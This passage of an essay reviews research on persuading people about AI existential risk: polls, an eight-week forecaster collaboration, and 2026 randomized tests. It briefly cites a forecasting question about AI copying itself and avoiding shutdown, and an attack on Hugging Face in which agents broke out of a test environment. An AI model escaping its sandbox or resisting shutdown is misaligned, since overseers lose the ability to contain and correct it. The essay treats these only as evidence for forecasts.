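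AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the difference between the polls. That is plausible, since overall estimates also rose in both polls that left out the counterarguments. But participants weren't randomly assigned to read one version or the other, so anything else that changed between the polls might have contributed. The way people entered their estimates did matter, since they gave substantially lower answers when they had to press a button marked with a range and changed their answers more often when they used a slider.

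The control text, a paragraph about music, is the biggest problem for ranking the arguments. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, although it was the third worst at raising risk estimates. This is another reason to distrust tests that only ask people which message they find compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their risk estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy, and many of these answers are probably noise.

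The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, although advocates often cite it. A reader commenting on the post offered an explanation. The argument gave expert estimates of up to about 5%, while participants started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Learning that experts say 5% gives someone who starts at 24% a good reason to lower their estimate, and someone who starts at 1% an equally good reason to raise it.

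If that explanation is right, one honest sentence can move two listeners in opposite directions without either being irrational. Each listener moves toward the number in the message, so this isn't backlash in Coppock's sense. Comparing participants who began above 5% with those who began below it would test this, but AI Impacts does not report results by starting estimate.

The expert figure suits an audience that thinks the danger is close to zero, but it may reassure one that is already alarmed. Soares's version, in which experts disagree over whether the chance is a few percent or above 90%, might avoid this problem, though AI Impacts did not test it.

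The counterarguments raise a different difficulty, because Coppock's experiments and the main poll mostly show how people respond to hearing one side, while a legislator will hear from industry within a week. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and went up, but Soares answered them. Another reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which a later poll could test.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

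If short messages barely change estimates of catastrophe, perhaps people need much longer to understand one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to work out together why they disagreed. The worried group were all experts in the field, and the skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts.

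Skeptics and worried participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and spoke on video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
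| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups moved slightly toward each other, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release. There was also no control group of similar people who read the news for eight weeks without joining the discussion.

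Such a small change after so much work counts against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the case properly, but it doesn't show that ordinary people are as hard to persuade. The institute chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, most of them had thought about forecasting or AI for years, and some had professional reputations to consider. They resemble the experts at the Harvard event more than the newcomers.

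The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which were questions that events would usually answer by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to reduce a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

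Even a good crux closes little of the gap between skeptics and worried forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks an alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Even after more than tripling, her estimate would be over 20 points below that of a worried forecaster at 25%.

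The two sides also differed on which questions mattered most. Skeptics most wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen seeking power in harmful ways, while worried participants most wanted to know how alignment research would go. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that settling one side's main uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. For instance, reports of good progress on alignment might reassure a worried researcher but mean little to a skeptic who never expected the problem to arise.

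The two groups approached these questions with different habits of reasoning. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to follow a long argument to an unfamiliar conclusion. A speaker who argues step by step from training to takeover is therefore using the kind of argument these skeptics trusted least, while a demonstration gives them something they said would change their minds.

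One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat a colleague's change of mind as a sign that something important had come to light than follow it just to agree with people they respect. Either way, one respected skeptic who becomes worried may persuade other skeptics better than another well-known advocate could.

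### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. These outcomes included extinction, a fall of half in the human population, and very low well-being.

Timing accounts for some of the change. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the worried and 90% among the skeptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long period in which AI was very capable and people remained in charge. Some thought physical abilities would matter more than cognitive ones for causing great harm, and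 some expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people.

The question about the longer period also covered more kinds of harm. Someone can think that killing every human is very difficult and still fear that AI will leave most people miserable. One reader of the summary said he thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Rosenberg and colleagues lengthened the period and widened the definition at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each change.

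Several of these skeptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance that most of humanity dies called for the same policy as a 25% chance. A speaker might therefore reach some skeptics by asking what should be in place before AI becomes the dominant force, without insisting on a date. But someone who expects that to happen in 2450 can agree completely and still see no reason to act this year.

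### The skeptics' forecasts since then

Superforecasters with excellent records in other fields seem to have badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. In a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki, and AI reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 9.7% as the probability they assigned to a set of benchmark results that later occurred. Both accounts are secondhand, and they concern the 2022 tournament, not the 11 skeptics of 2023.

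The 2023 collaboration gives a reason to doubt that such people will also raise their estimates of catastrophe by much. Neither progress in many AI capabilities nor AI's near-term effects on the economy turned out to be a strong crux. The skeptics had already accepted that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. A gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on what they doubted, which was that AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, that it could easily kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond in time.

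The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke out of a test environment, is closer to the real-world demonstration that the skeptics said would move them. It is less clear whether the attack would satisfy the question about METR, because that question also included an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Asking the 11 skeptics for new estimates would take little effort and could show whether they respond to evidence as they predicted, and whether the response is as small as the example above implies.

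A later survey shows how much people still disagree about AI risk when they assume fast progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, which is far short of extinction. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that many people had died. Persuading a near-term skeptic that AI will advance quickly may therefore turn her into something like an alignment optimist, who needs a different argument.

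### Randomized tests from 2026

Some experiments from 2026 divide participants by their prior attitude to AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests AIM, a tool people use to write personalized what-if stories about distant policy risks. The researchers compared its effects with those of a vignette and a placebo, and checked whether the results differed between people with favorable and unfavorable views of AI. The table shows AIM's advantage in standard deviations of participants' attitudes, with 95% confidence intervals.

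| Comparison | Unfavorable view of AI | Favorable view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, against the vignette | +0.25 (−0.02 to +0.51) | +0.13 (−0.06 to +0.32) |
| Study 1, against the placebo | +0.03 (−0.24 to +0.31) | +0.12 (−0.05 to +0.29) |
| Study 2, against the vignette | +0.42 (+0.11 to +0.73) | +0.58 (+0.41 to +0.75) |
| Study 2, against the placebo | +0.76 (+0.45 to +1.06) | +0.62 (+0.46 to +0.79) |

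None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, and the stories also made risks feel closer to people who disliked AI. This fits parallel persuasion. But the intervals for people with unfavorable views are wide, and the effect in the last row came close to depending significantly on prior attitude (p = 0.053), so there could easily be a moderate difference between the groups.

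AI also helped deliver the message, so participants who disliked AI were to some extent getting it from a source they distrusted. It is encouraging that the stories still worked. But whether someone likes AI is a poor guide to which claim they doubt. A growth enthusiast and an alignment optimist would probably both count as favorable, and so might a near-term skeptic who finds chatbots useful.

Prior beliefs seem to matter more when researchers ask about the policy itself. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants chose between regulatory packages with different features. Those who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for rules that put safety first. People with internationalist attitudes clearly preferred international to national regulation, while those with nationalist attitudes showed almost no such preference. Left-right ideology predicted little.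 The study did not test persuasion, but it suggests that two people could be equally worried after hearing a message and still disagree about a treaty.

Engagious and Trippenbach et al. sorted their participants by demographics or politics, so their tests also don't show whether the same message moves people with different starting beliefs. A better experiment would first record when people expect AGI, whether they think developers can control it, and what they think would be lost by delaying it. Participants would then be randomly assigned to read an argument about timing, one about control, or neither, before researchers measured each belief again along with support for a particular law.

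Detecting a difference between audiences would require a large experiment. Suppose an argument raises support for a law by 5 percentage points among alignment optimists, about Coppock's usual figure, and by 2.5 points among near-term skeptics. With a yes-or-no question and equal groups, an experiment testing only this argument on these two audiences would need about 24,600 participants to reduce the margin of error on that difference to 2.5 points. Also asking participants about the law beforehand could reduce that number by more than half if their answers are fairly stable. A study of ordinary size could easily find no difference between the audiences even if the argument worked twice as well on one.
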